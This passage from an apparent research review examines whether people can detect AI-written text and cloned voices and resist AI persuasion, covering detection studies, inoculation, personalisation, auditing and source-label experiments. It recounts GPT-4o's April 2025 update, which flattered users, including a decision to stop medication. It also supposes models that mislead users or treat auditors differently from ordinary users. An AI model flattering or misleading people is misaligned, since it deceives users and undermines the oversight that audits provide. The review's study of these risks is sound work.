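Tests of AI models provide good evidence that current AI text still has a recognisable style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to judge who wrote each of about 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. When a text came from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company 98% of the time. To explain their judgements, the models cited features that earlier research had linked to AI writing. Experienced readers might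 still be able to use the same features, but the study did not test people.

Most AI text also reaches readers through a person who may want to hide its origin. In Tabach (2026), *Can Humans Detect AI?*, 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot, and about half were warned beforehand that a detector would scan the result. Judges then compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature that Tabach measured. The difference is small, and may be less certain than the 1,999 comparisons suggest, because they all use texts by the same 21 writers.

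### Is this voice artificial?

A listener can ask whether a machine produced a voice and, separately, whether the voice belongs to the person it sounds like. The questions are separate because a voice may sound like a particular man even when it is obviously synthetic, and may sound natural without resembling him.

Barrington and colleagues tested whether people can tell a machine's voice from a person's, using 300 listeners and clones of 220 people made with ElevenLabs' commercial service. Listeners heard one clip at a time, usually a few seconds long, and did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used single sentences and compared clones of real people with generic AI voices, which don't imitate a particular person. The first test used separate groups of listeners for the two kinds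 of AI voice, and the second mixed all the voices together. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges heard whole spoken dialogues, some between two people and some between a person and a machine.

| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 33% |
| Clones, first test (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 38% |
| Clones, second test (Lavan and colleagues) | 30% | 28% |
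| Generic AI voices, first test (Lavan and colleagues) | 59% | 19% |
| Generic AI voices, second test (Lavan and colleagues) | 61% | 28% |
| Spoken dialogues (*Human or Machine?*) | 84% | 30% |

Lavan's listeners could barely distinguish clones from people, since they called real voices artificial almost as often as they did clones. The researchers had made the task hard by removing breaths, hesitations and noise from both kinds of recording. A fraudster could clean up a fake in the same way, but real callers breathe and hesitate, so the test probably somewhat understates people's ability to tell clones from real voices. Dialogues were much easier to judge, perhaps because a machine must also respond sensibly and at the right moment.

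*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies of voice detection, many of which reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. The choice of cloning system alone could change accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, so a good result against one system is weak evidence of how well people will detect another. In the paper's own experiment with 30 people, a light additional task did not generally make listeners worse at detecting cloned voices.

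Brief practice doesn't seem to help listeners much in recognising AI speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues played 30 people about 12 minutes of recordings labelled as human or AI. Afterwards, the listeners were barely better at telling the two apart, although their brain activity had begun to differ between them. The study didn't test whether months of labelled examples would help listeners the way daily chatbot use seems to have helped Russell's readers.

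When voice clones are rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate means that most of the callers people suspect are real. Suppose that one in every 100 callers is a clone, and that listeners make mistakes at the rates Barrington and colleagues measured. Among 10,000 calls, they would catch 61 of the 100 clones and wrongly suspect about 3,200 of the 9,900 real callers. Fewer than 2% of their suspicions would be correct.

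### Is this the person I know?

To test identity, Barrington and colleagues played two clips to 304 other listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. The median listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two genuine clips of the same speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. If rejecting a clone counts as a hit and rejecting the genuine speaker counts as a false alarm, the median hit rate was 17% and the median false alarm rate was 0%.

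Tang and Groh (2026) repeated the comparison in *VIPBench* on a much larger scale, with 100 public figures and a newer cloning system. Listeners rejected 41% of the clones, but they also rejected 31% of genuine recordings of the same person, probably because a voice varies so much from one occasion to another. The genuine recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and when both clips came from a single recording, listeners rejected only about 10%. A mother who hears her son upset and out of breath on a bad line already expects him to sound different.

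In nearly four fifths of the trials, however, the listeners could not correctly name the speaker. Tang and Groh cite earlier research which found that people recognise familiar voices from long-term memory and are much less accurate at matching unfamiliar ones. A relative of the speaker might therefore do better, but the evidence is mixed.

In one study reviewed by Gohsen and colleagues, listeners recognised a clone of the voice of a university professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time. In López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, 28 Spanish listeners judged real and cloned celebrity interviews. They were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But López-Jareño and colleagues mention a survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar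 voices and about 50% for unfamiliar ones.

According to CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, personal experience with a speaker may also keep a listener from judging the sound impartially. The researchers have so far studied celebrities' voices and plan to move on to those of family and friends, which matter most for fraud.

Real scams add other evidence of identity besides the voice, and criminals can fake some of that too. *It Really Worked!*, a small study of simulated scam calls among relatives and friends, combined a cloned voice with a forged caller ID, so that the call seemed to come from a number the person trusted. Unlike a listener in an experiment, a victim can ask a question that only the real person could answer, or hang up and call that person back. Neither check depends on hearing that the voice is fake, but the victim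 must either become suspicious in the middle of an apparent emergency or already be in the habit of checking.

### How long a sign lasts

The word "delve" is probably the best-known sign of AI writing. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, words it favoured became far more common in academic papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) finds that their use often grew by more than 3,000% in science and engineering.

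Researchers publicly identified "delve", "intricate" and similar words as signs of AI writing in March and April 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT appeared. Some readers had surely noticed them earlier. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) tracked the same words in the abstracts of scientific preprints and found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline at about the time researchers identified them. The words therefore became less useful as signs almost as soon as people could read about them.

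Several groups could have caused the decline. The share f of abstracts that contain the word is

f = a × m × k + (1 − a) × h

- a is the share of abstracts written with AI.
- m is the share of the AI's drafts that contain the word.
- k is the share of those drafts in which the user leaves it in.
- h is the share of abstracts written without AI that contain the word.

Model makers can lower m by changing how they train a model, and users can lower it by telling the model to avoid the word. Users can lower k by deleting the word from the model's text. People who write without AI can lower h by avoiding the word if it might get them accused of using AI.

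Suppose that AI helps write 20% of abstracts, 10% of AI drafts contain "delve", users never remove it, and 0.5% of unaided abstracts contain it. Then f, the share of all abstracts containing the word, is 2.4%. If AI use later doubles to 40% while f falls to 1.5%, and the rate in unaided abstracts stays the same, only 3% of AI-assisted abstracts contain the word. That rate has fallen by 70%, but f has fallen by less than 40%. Growing AI use can therefore hide how quickly a sign of AI writing is disappearing from AI-assisted text.

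Counts of published words show only how often the word appears, and no study seems to have measured how much each group contributed to its decline. The timing suggests that users and other writers reacted to the publicity, because they could delete the word the same day. But OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, so a change in how often models produce the word may have contributed. Researchers could partly settle this by asking old and new models to write the same abstracts and counting the word in the raw drafts. If the newer drafts contained it just as often, people must have been removing it or telling the models to avoid it.

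A sign of AI writing can also become less reliable when people start to write like AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites research suggesting that human writing may be starting to resemble AI output. This would raise h in the formula, so a reader who treats the word as a sign of AI would wrongly accuse more people, even if the models had not changed.

The usual signs of a cloned voice have also become less reliable. The technology site Notebookcheck checked six that guides commonly recommend and concluded that only one, which doesn't involve sound, still works. Two of the most popular signs, a lack of background noise and a lack of breathing, did not appear in the official German guidance that other guides had been copying, and seem to have spread through repetition. Gohsen and colleagues note that modern systems can imitate breathing. Outdated advice may be worse than none, because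 someone who hears the caller breathe may feel reassured.

AI text can still be recognised after it loses a single telltale sign. "Delve" was already in decline when Russell's readers caught nearly every AI-written article, and software still recognises AI prose from 2026. A whole style, including its sentence rhythms and ways of ending, is harder to edit out than one word, but it is also harder to describe and teach. The signs that spread fastest from person to person are therefore likely to be the ones that persuaders can remove most easily.

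### Are people already ignoring AI text?

Some commentators argue that internet users have become more alert to AI text and now ignore it, so unsolicited AI persuasion may have become less effective. The experienced readers show that people can learn to recognise AI text. Complaints about AI-written posts are also easy to find, but they cover only the posts people recognised, so we can't tell from them how many go unnoticed.

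Suppose a woman reads 100 AI-written posts in a month, 30 crude and 70 careful. She spots 27 of the crude ones and 3 of the careful ones. She remembers 30 successes and no failures, because she thinks people wrote the other 70 posts. She concludes that AI text is easy to recognise, although she caught only 30% of it. If she also wrongly accuses a few human writers, she will probably count those as successes too.

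People who are bad at recognising AI-written text can still be confident in their judgements. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the inexperienced readers did little better than guessing but rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. The experienced readers, who were nearly always right, rated theirs at 4.4.

Public accusations are equally hard to interpret. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews that accuse a book of being AI-written, but leaves open whether the reviewers were right. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, human raters looked for AI-written survey answers, and separate checks supported 80% of their suspicions. The paper attributes their success mainly to respondents who made no effort to hide their use of AI. A persuasion campaign would have good reason to hide it.

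A better test would track hits and false alarms over several years, as one study of voices has done. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) found that the hit rate for fake audio slipped from 72.9% in 2021 to 71.2% in 2026, while the false-alarm rate rose from 27.3% to 35.9%, according to ValidSoft, a company that sells voice-detection software. Fake voices improved greatly in those years, so listeners may have had to learn something to keep catching about as many. But they also rejected more real voices, and the gap between the two rates shrank from about 46 points to 35. People seem to have become more suspicious of voices in general and worse at telling real ones from fakes.

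## Can resistance spread when each person is persuaded in private?

A warning may protect people who can't recognise a misleading message themselves. When a misleading advertisement runs on television, one viewer may know that a figure in it is wrong and tell her family, a comedian may mock it, and a rival candidate may answer it the next day. They don't need to describe the advertisement, because many people have seen it. The boycott of The Sun in Liverpool grew out of this kind of shared exposure. A chatbot user who gets the same wrong figure in a private conversation doesn't know whether anyone else got it, and has less reason to bring it up.

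### Does talking pass resistance on?

Most research on how resistance spreads concerns inoculation, which builds resistance by showing people a weakened example of a misleading argument or tactic and refuting it. In *Spreading inoculation*, Compton and Pfau (2009) argued that the benefits should also reach people who were never inoculated. Inoculation makes people more involved in an issue and alerts them that their view is under threat, so they are likely to talk about the issue with others.

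Ivanov, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Postinoculation Talk on Resistance to Influence*, found that inoculation led people to talk more about the issue, and that this talk appeared to strengthen their resistance to a later opposing message. A later article, *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, describes such talk as counterarguing out loud. However, people who cared more about the issue may have both talked more and resisted more. The result also covers only the people who talked, so it doesn't show whether their listeners became more resistant.

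Compton, van der Linden and colleagues suggest in *Inoculation theory in the post‐truth era* (2021) that inoculation's greatest strength may be its ability to spread. They write that passing a message on has proved as effective as the original treatment, but the research they cite for this dates from 1986 and 2007, before Compton and Pfau proposed the idea.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weak. In June 2019, a post about *Bad News*, a game in which players build a fake-news empire, received more than 67,000 upvotes on Reddit. *Postinoculation talk on social media* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) analysed 36,127 comments and found that people who had commented on the post later argued against misinformation more than a control group did, but only by about 0.035 standard deviations. The commenters had also chosen to join the discussion, and some may have read about the game without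 playing it.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) ran the most direct test, described in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*. Americans played a 15-minute game about four tactics common in vaccine misinformation, such as fake experts and emotional stories. Each player then wrote a message of at least 100 characters to protect someone who had not played. About ten days later, each person in a second group read one of these messages and wrote their own, and ten days after that a third group read the second group's messages. Everyone rated 12 invented social media posts, some manipulative and some not. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between the ratings of the two kinds.

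| What participants received | Days until the test | Gain in discernment (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game | 0–10 | 0.76 | 0.04 to 1.47 |
| The game | 11–20 | 0.28 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| The game twice, ten days apart | 11–20 after the first | 0.43 | 0.12 to 0.74 |
| A message from a player | About 1–10 | 0.13 | −0.13 to 0.39 |
| A message from a reader of a player's message | About 1–10 | 0.22 | −0.22 to 0.66 |

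Neither kind of message had a detectable effect. The researchers split the final sample of 3,805 people across five groups and 31 possible test days, so the intervals are wide enough to include both no protection and a useful amount.

In their messages, players often mentioned emotional stories and conspiracy theories, which the game had taught them to notice. The second group mostly told people to check sources and do research, and those earlier topics were no longer among the most common words in their messages. A specific warning had become general advice after being passed on once. Such advice doesn't help anyone recognise a particular tactic, and it may increase general suspicion instead.

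The experiment may understate what happens between friends, who can answer questions and repeat a warning. It may also overstate it, because the researchers removed irrelevant messages before showing the rest to anyone, which nobody does in ordinary life. Basol's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Essays on resistance against persuasion*, is more favourable and reports that people do benefit from second-hand inoculation. It is therefore still unclear how much resistance spreads through talk, even when people have something specific to pass on.

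### Herd immunity against persuasion

Researchers often compare the spread of resistance to herd immunity. Once enough people are immune to a disease, an infected person meets too few others who can catch it, so the outbreak dies out and even people who are not immune are safe.

The same reasoning applies to a false belief that spreads from person to person. Suppose that each persuaded person would persuade R others if nobody resisted. If a share p of the population resists completely, and people meet at random, each persuaded person persuades only

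R × (1 − p)

others. The spread dies out when this number is below 1, which happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/R.

If R is 1.5, the threshold is one third. If half the population resists, 100 persuaded people persuade 75 others, who persuade about 56, and so on. The total, including the first 100, ends at about 400, however large the population is. Most people who would have believed the claim never hear it from anyone they know.

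Partial resistance raises the threshold. If resistance blocks only a share e of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the share of people who need it is (1 − 1/R) / e. With R at 1.5 and e at 0.5, two thirds of the population need it, compared with one third if it blocked every attempt. With R at 3 and the same e, the formula gives 133%, so the belief would keep spreading even if everyone had the training. If resistance also fades over time, the threshold is even harder to maintain.

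In *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (2022), Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues explored a more realistic version with a computer simulation. Its citizens exchange views, judge the credibility of sources, and cut ties with peers whose information they no longer find credible. They also reject messages in which they detect signs of misinformation. In one scenario, 60% of citizens receive training in the first round, and in another, 20% receive it on each of three occasions. The training makes citizens more sensitive to these signs, wears off over time, and has a 5% chance of passing to peers.

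Training reduced the influence of a biased broadcaster and caused few wrongful rejections of accurate messages. It worked better when 60% received it at once, because citizens soon became confident in their beliefs and stopped listening to new information. Pilditch and colleagues call 60% "probably optimistic", but see the result as proof in principle that herd immunity is achievable.

Two of the model's assumptions make this conclusion less relevant to AI. Misleading messages in the simulation carry cues that training helps citizens detect, but an AI persuader may leave few such cues. The model also counts citizens who got the training from a peer as trained, but in the experiment, real people lost much of the content when they passed it on.

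### When the persuader contacts everyone directly

Herd immunity protects people only from beliefs that other people would have passed to them. Suppose an AI talks to each of a million people and persuades 1% of those who do not resist. It persuades 10,000 people if nobody resists, about 6,700 if a third do, and 1,000 if 90% do. The risk to each person who does not resist is 1% in every case. However many others resist, that risk does not fall, because the AI reaches each person directly instead of through other believers.

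Resistance still limits how far a belief spreads when people the AI has persuaded talk to their friends. With R at 1.5 and half the population resistant, the AI would persuade 5,000 people directly, and word of mouth would raise the total to just under 20,000. If 80% resisted, it would persuade 2,000 directly and fewer than 3,000 in total. Herd immunity therefore stops most of the onward spread, but some beliefs hardly spread by word of mouth. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to buy a particular insurance policy, for example, may never mention it.

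Resistant people might also protect others by making persuasion too expensive. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they listen. He cites an estimate that an AI campaign would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If half the voters it would have persuaded became resistant, and the campaign could not tell which ones, its cost per persuaded voter would double to $96 to $150, and it might give up. But an assistant that people already consult has their attention, so its developer would pay almost nothing extra to persuade them. The developer could also learn which users resist and concentrate on the rest.

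### How much does tailoring add?

A warning is less useful if each person faces a different approach. But an AI persuader has a reason to vary its approach only if that works better. It could adapt to a profile of the person, what they say during the conversation, or what it has learned about them over months.

Early research on whether personal profiles make AI more persuasive gave mixed results. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, as Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) recount in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. When GPT-4 had its opponent's demographic details, the odds of the opponent agreeing with it more afterwards were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. This compares a personalised AI with a person, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the details. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT messages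 matched to people's psychological traits were more effective than generic ones, but Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no such advantage, according to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026). For their meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues found only one study that had explicitly tested an AI with personalisation.

The 19-model British study is much larger and isolates the effect of personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's opening rating and written reasons for it. They also trained models on data that included nine further details, such as age, gender and party, and in some conditions used those details to choose the most promising reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to argue with facts added about five times as much as personalisation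 did on average.

Newer experiments also suggest that profiles have a small or unreliable effect. Eder and colleagues told GPT-5 to act as an extrovert or an introvert, then had 1,000 British adults discuss a topic with it for up to five minutes. Participants changed their opinions by about 0.20 points on a five-point scale with either personality, and matching the AI's personality to theirs made no difference. They put more trust in a model that shared their opinion, but a model that disagreed with them changed their views more. Part of that larger change may be an artefact, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without persuasion.

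*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a persuader with poor data may do better not to personalise. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional scenario while an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations. They tended to side with the assistant even when it had not adapted to them.

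These results weaken the targeting claim. If generic arguments work almost as well as personalised ones, most users may hear much the same arguments, so one user's warning could help others. But AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, which is hard to turn into a useful warning.

### Conversation and long acquaintance

In the British study, models without a profile could still read everything the participant typed, so the 0.43-point gain is what a profile adds to a conversation that already responds to the person. Responding to the person may matter more than having a profile, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were roughly 3 to 4 points more persuasive in conversation than in a written message.

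Those gains also come from the greater length of a conversation, so they don't show how much the AI gains by responding to each person. Researchers could test this by showing some participants the AI's side of someone else's conversation. If it persuaded them as much as a live exchange, responding to each person would matter little, and one user's transcript would be a good guide to what others will hear.

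An AI's responses can also improve a conversation without making it more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes research in which an AI varied its emotional language and personality while asking for charitable donations. People's trust and sense of empathy changed, but their donations did not change consistently.

The effect of long acquaintance is much less certain. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about the user.

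All three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent, more useful and closer to them, and became more willing to take its advice. Repeated contact seemed to matter more than what information the chatbot had. After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the group without personalisation. The chatbot with a memory had no stored information yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. In a task on the last day, people who had used it accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones.

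Nobody was trying to mislead the participants, who had only five days with the adviser. This experiment can't rule out that an adviser might learn, over years with the same person, which worries make them give in.

The study also found that after five days, people whose chatbot had either a memory or no personal information about them were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The group whose chatbot had a profile of them from a questionnaire did not show the same decline. Every group used AI, so Akbulut and colleagues can't be sure that the chatbots caused the decline. If they did, people who rely on an AI adviser would have fewer conversations in which somebody might tell them that its advice was bad.

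### What privacy removes and what it leaves

When people are persuaded in separate private conversations, critics and rivals have no common text to quote and correct. A friend who hears only "I've been reading about this" has little to respond to. There are also no bystanders, such as another guest at a dinner table who might show doubt or know that a figure is wrong.

But millions of users share the same few models, so their separate experiences are evidence about one source. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1% of its ten million users in a similar way. Even if only one in a thousand of those notices and posts the transcript, there will be 100 public reports. A human fraudster working alone leaves far fewer traces. The reports are useful only if someone collects them and sees that they describe the same behaviour, which is harder when the conversations are about different subjects.

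Auditors don't have to wait for users to complain. They can hold conversations with the model themselves and look for misleading behaviour. If it occurs in a share s of conversations, the chance that at least one of n test conversations contains it is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If auditors are looking for something that appears in 1% of conversations, checking 300 gives them a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in only one in 10,000, they need to check about 30,000 for the same chance.

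The calculation assumes that auditors recognise the behaviour when they see it, and that the model treats them like ordinary users. A slight political slant may be invisible in any single conversation, so auditors would have to ask matching questions about both sides many times and compare the answers. If a model misleads only elderly users in one region, random tests will mostly miss it. Auditors who open new accounts also cannot see how the model treats long-term users. To test this, some users would have to donate their histories, or auditors would have to maintain test accounts for months.

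### How users exposed GPT-4o's flattery

In spring 2025, ChatGPT users found a fault in GPT-4o, the model most of them used, by comparing their private conversations. After an OpenAI update, it had begun to praise almost anything they wrote. People posted screenshots of it praising absurd business plans or a decision to stop taking medication.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
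| 25–27 April | Users post examples of extravagant flattery |
| 27 April | Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledges the problem, and OpenAI changes the model's instructions late that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version |
| 29 April | Free users have the previous version back, and paying users are due to follow |

The reversal took about five days from the start of the release, while researchers took about 16 months to publicly identify "delve" as a sign of AI writing.

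OpenAI's account, published on 2 May, shows why pooling experiences mattered. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. In a trial before the full release, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which may have rewarded the flattery. A user may simply enjoy a compliment until they see the same one given to someone with a terrible idea, which gives them a reason to discount their own.

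Conditions favoured this kind of detection because a single screenshot could show the problem, very many people had the same version, and the company wanted to fix it. If the update had instead made the model slightly more favourable to one political party, no screenshot would have proved much. A developer that had introduced the behaviour deliberately might also have kept it and made it less obvious.

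OpenAI protected users by withdrawing the update, so the episode doesn't show that users had become harder to flatter. On 27 April, Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, which suggests that the flattery began with an earlier update and that users forced a reversal only once it became blatant.

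## Do people lower their guard because the adviser is a machine?

People can warn one another about an adviser only once they suspect it, and they may find less to suspect in a machine than in a person. A salesman earns commission and a campaigner wants votes, but a chatbot doesn't seem to have anything to gain. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar developed the idea of the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that a machine is more objective and accurate than a person. In 2019, he and Jinyoung Kim tested it on 160 people booking flights in an experiment. Participants gave their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one, especially if they already believed in the heuristic.

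Epistemic vigilance includes checking a speaker's motives, and listeners who can't think of a reason for the speaker to mislead them may stop checking. That is reasonable with a disinterested stranger. A chatbot also has no personal motives, but the company that trained it or the campaign that wrote its instructions may have reasons to mislead.

Suppose a man who is behind on his rent asks a chatbot whether to take out a loan. He may think it has no stake in his decision (perceived neutrality), is better at the sums than his brother (perceived competence), and won't think less of him for asking. He could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, if the chatbot's maker takes a fee from lenders, the advice may be biased even if the sums are correct.

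*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were credited to an AI, and other research in which people worried less about the impression they made on a computer. People also seem to treat competence as a sign of neutrality. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026), participants thought an AI fact-checker was less biased if they had read that it was more accurate. They also thought a system described as 97% accurate was less biased if the description also called it industry-leading.

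### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older research on forecasting software seems to contradict the machine heuristic. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake, a pattern known as algorithm aversion.

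By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Their participants estimated quantities and made predictions, such as how popular songs would be. This algorithm appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of machines and lower them sharply after a visible mistake. Experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this account, because an AI adviser's record affected people's trust more than a human adviser's did. Trust also depends on the kind of task. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a "word-of-machine" effect, found by Longoni and Cian, in which people preferred AI recommendations mainly for choices about practical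 qualities rather than enjoyment. Ballot and colleagues cite evidence that aversion is stronger for high-stakes tasks in health care.

Algorithm aversion supports the adaptation argument only where people can see the algorithm's mistakes. They could become sceptical of a chatbot's arithmetic and still assume it is politically neutral.

### Arguing less with a machine

People may also resist an AI less because they don't bother to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to persuade each participant of the opposite view.

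Participants who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded more. They also disagreed less openly, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

1. People think an AI is harder to persuade than a person.
2. Part of the satisfaction of arguing is the chance of changing someone's mind, so arguing with an AI seems less worthwhile.
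3. People who argue have to think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it.
4. People who don't argue therefore hold their view less firmly and are easier to persuade.

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable. Many said it couldn't truly hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded.

The later experiments tested this explanation by changing the conditions. Participants argued more, and the AI label's advantage shrank, when they were told that the AI could be persuaded or had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not reply to, as the explanation predicts. These results are better evidence for the mechanism than a correlation between arguing less and being persuaded more would be. But Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, and the topic was when to exercise, which few people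 care deeply about.

The mechanism also differs from the machine heuristic. Someone who thinks a company has hard-coded a chatbot's opinions doesn't think the chatbot is neutral, but may still see no point in arguing with it. Telling people that AI has built-in opinions might therefore fail to make them argue back.

*How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) offers an explanation closer to the heuristic. In four studies with 2,061 people, participants were more receptive to messages against their own views when the messages came from an AI, which they thought was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala says that people often don't want to hear someone who is trying to convince them. Being willing to consider a message is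 different from being persuaded by it, so these results don't contradict Tomaino's finding that the AI label gave one-way messages no advantage.

A third result is harder to interpret. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran with GPT-4, people who believed their opponent was an AI changed their views more, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. But these participants were guessing, and about 75% of those who faced GPT-4 guessed correctly. People who have just lost a debate may prefer to think a machine won, so being persuaded could have influenced their guess.

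### When the label makes no difference, or weakens the message

Ballot and colleagues found that an AI label made people harder to persuade, the reverse of what they had expected. Their 554 participants, from Britain and the United States, had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine, and each named a COVID conspiracy theory they believed. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds with participants in two of the three groups. One group knew they were talking to an AI, while the other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this believable. The control group chatted about the fire service.

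Belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 with the AI label and by about 13 with the human label. Participants did not argue back significantly less with the supposed AI, but they saw it as less neutral and a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about two thirds of the difference in persuasion. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so they may have called the AI biased because it had just argued against something they believed.

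The comparison is also weaker because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, about a third of those who would otherwise have been in the human-label group. These people may have been harder to persuade. If none of them had changed their minds, including them would have cut the human label's effect from 13 points to about 9, which is still more than 7, but only slightly.

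An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025), with 955 people and a similar procedure, found no significant difference between an AI label and a human expert label. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that people who thought they were talking to an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language. They may have put in less effort, as Tomaino's participants seem to have done, but they were no easier to persuade. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* describes another experiment, in which people talked to GPT-4o labelled as an expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. The label made no clear difference either.

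Other researchers have tested labels on text that people only read. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), participants rated the same advice as less effective and less authentic when they thought ChatGPT, rather than another online worker, had written it. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026) compared texts marked as AI-produced with texts that named no source, and found no significant difference in trust or in willingness to act on the information.

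| Experiment | Task | Alternative to the AI label | Result of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Discuss a matter of opinion | Another participant | More persuasion |
| Ballot and colleagues | Discuss a COVID conspiracy theory | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Less persuasion |
| Boissin and colleagues | Discuss a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief | Human expert | No significant difference |
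| Tech Policy Press | Discuss a false or unsupported belief | Expert or layperson | No clear difference |
| *Me vs. the machine?* | Read advice | Another online worker | Lower ratings |
| *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* | Read information | No source named | No significant difference |

The effect of the label probably depends on how much people care about the subject. Someone who doesn't much mind when he exercises will argue mainly if he enjoys it, and arguing with a machine is less enjoyable, but someone who distrusts a vaccine has a reason to argue with anybody. The effect probably also depends on which human the machine is compared with, since a journalist may seem more neutral than an anonymous stranger. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm either explanation, but together they don't support the idea that people generally lower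 their guard with a machine.

Even in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the partner that was openly an AI reduced belief by 7.9 points compared with the control conversation. Rules that require chatbots to identify themselves (discussed in the next section) would not remove that effect.

### Do fluency and helpfulness get past people's defences?

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that AI can get past epistemic vigilance without deceiving anyone, through features such as fluency and helpfulness that he calls "honest non-signals". In people, these features are evidence of knowledge and goodwill, because a person who explains a mortgage clearly has usually had to learn about mortgages, and one who spends an hour helping a stranger gives up that hour. They are much weaker evidence in an AI, which can be fluent and helpful with almost no effort. People have learned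 to discount claims such as "the best pizza in town" because they know that anyone can make them, but an AI's fluency and helpfulness look as if they took real effort.

Maynard suggests four ways in which this could weaken vigilance.

- Fluent text is easy to process, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth.
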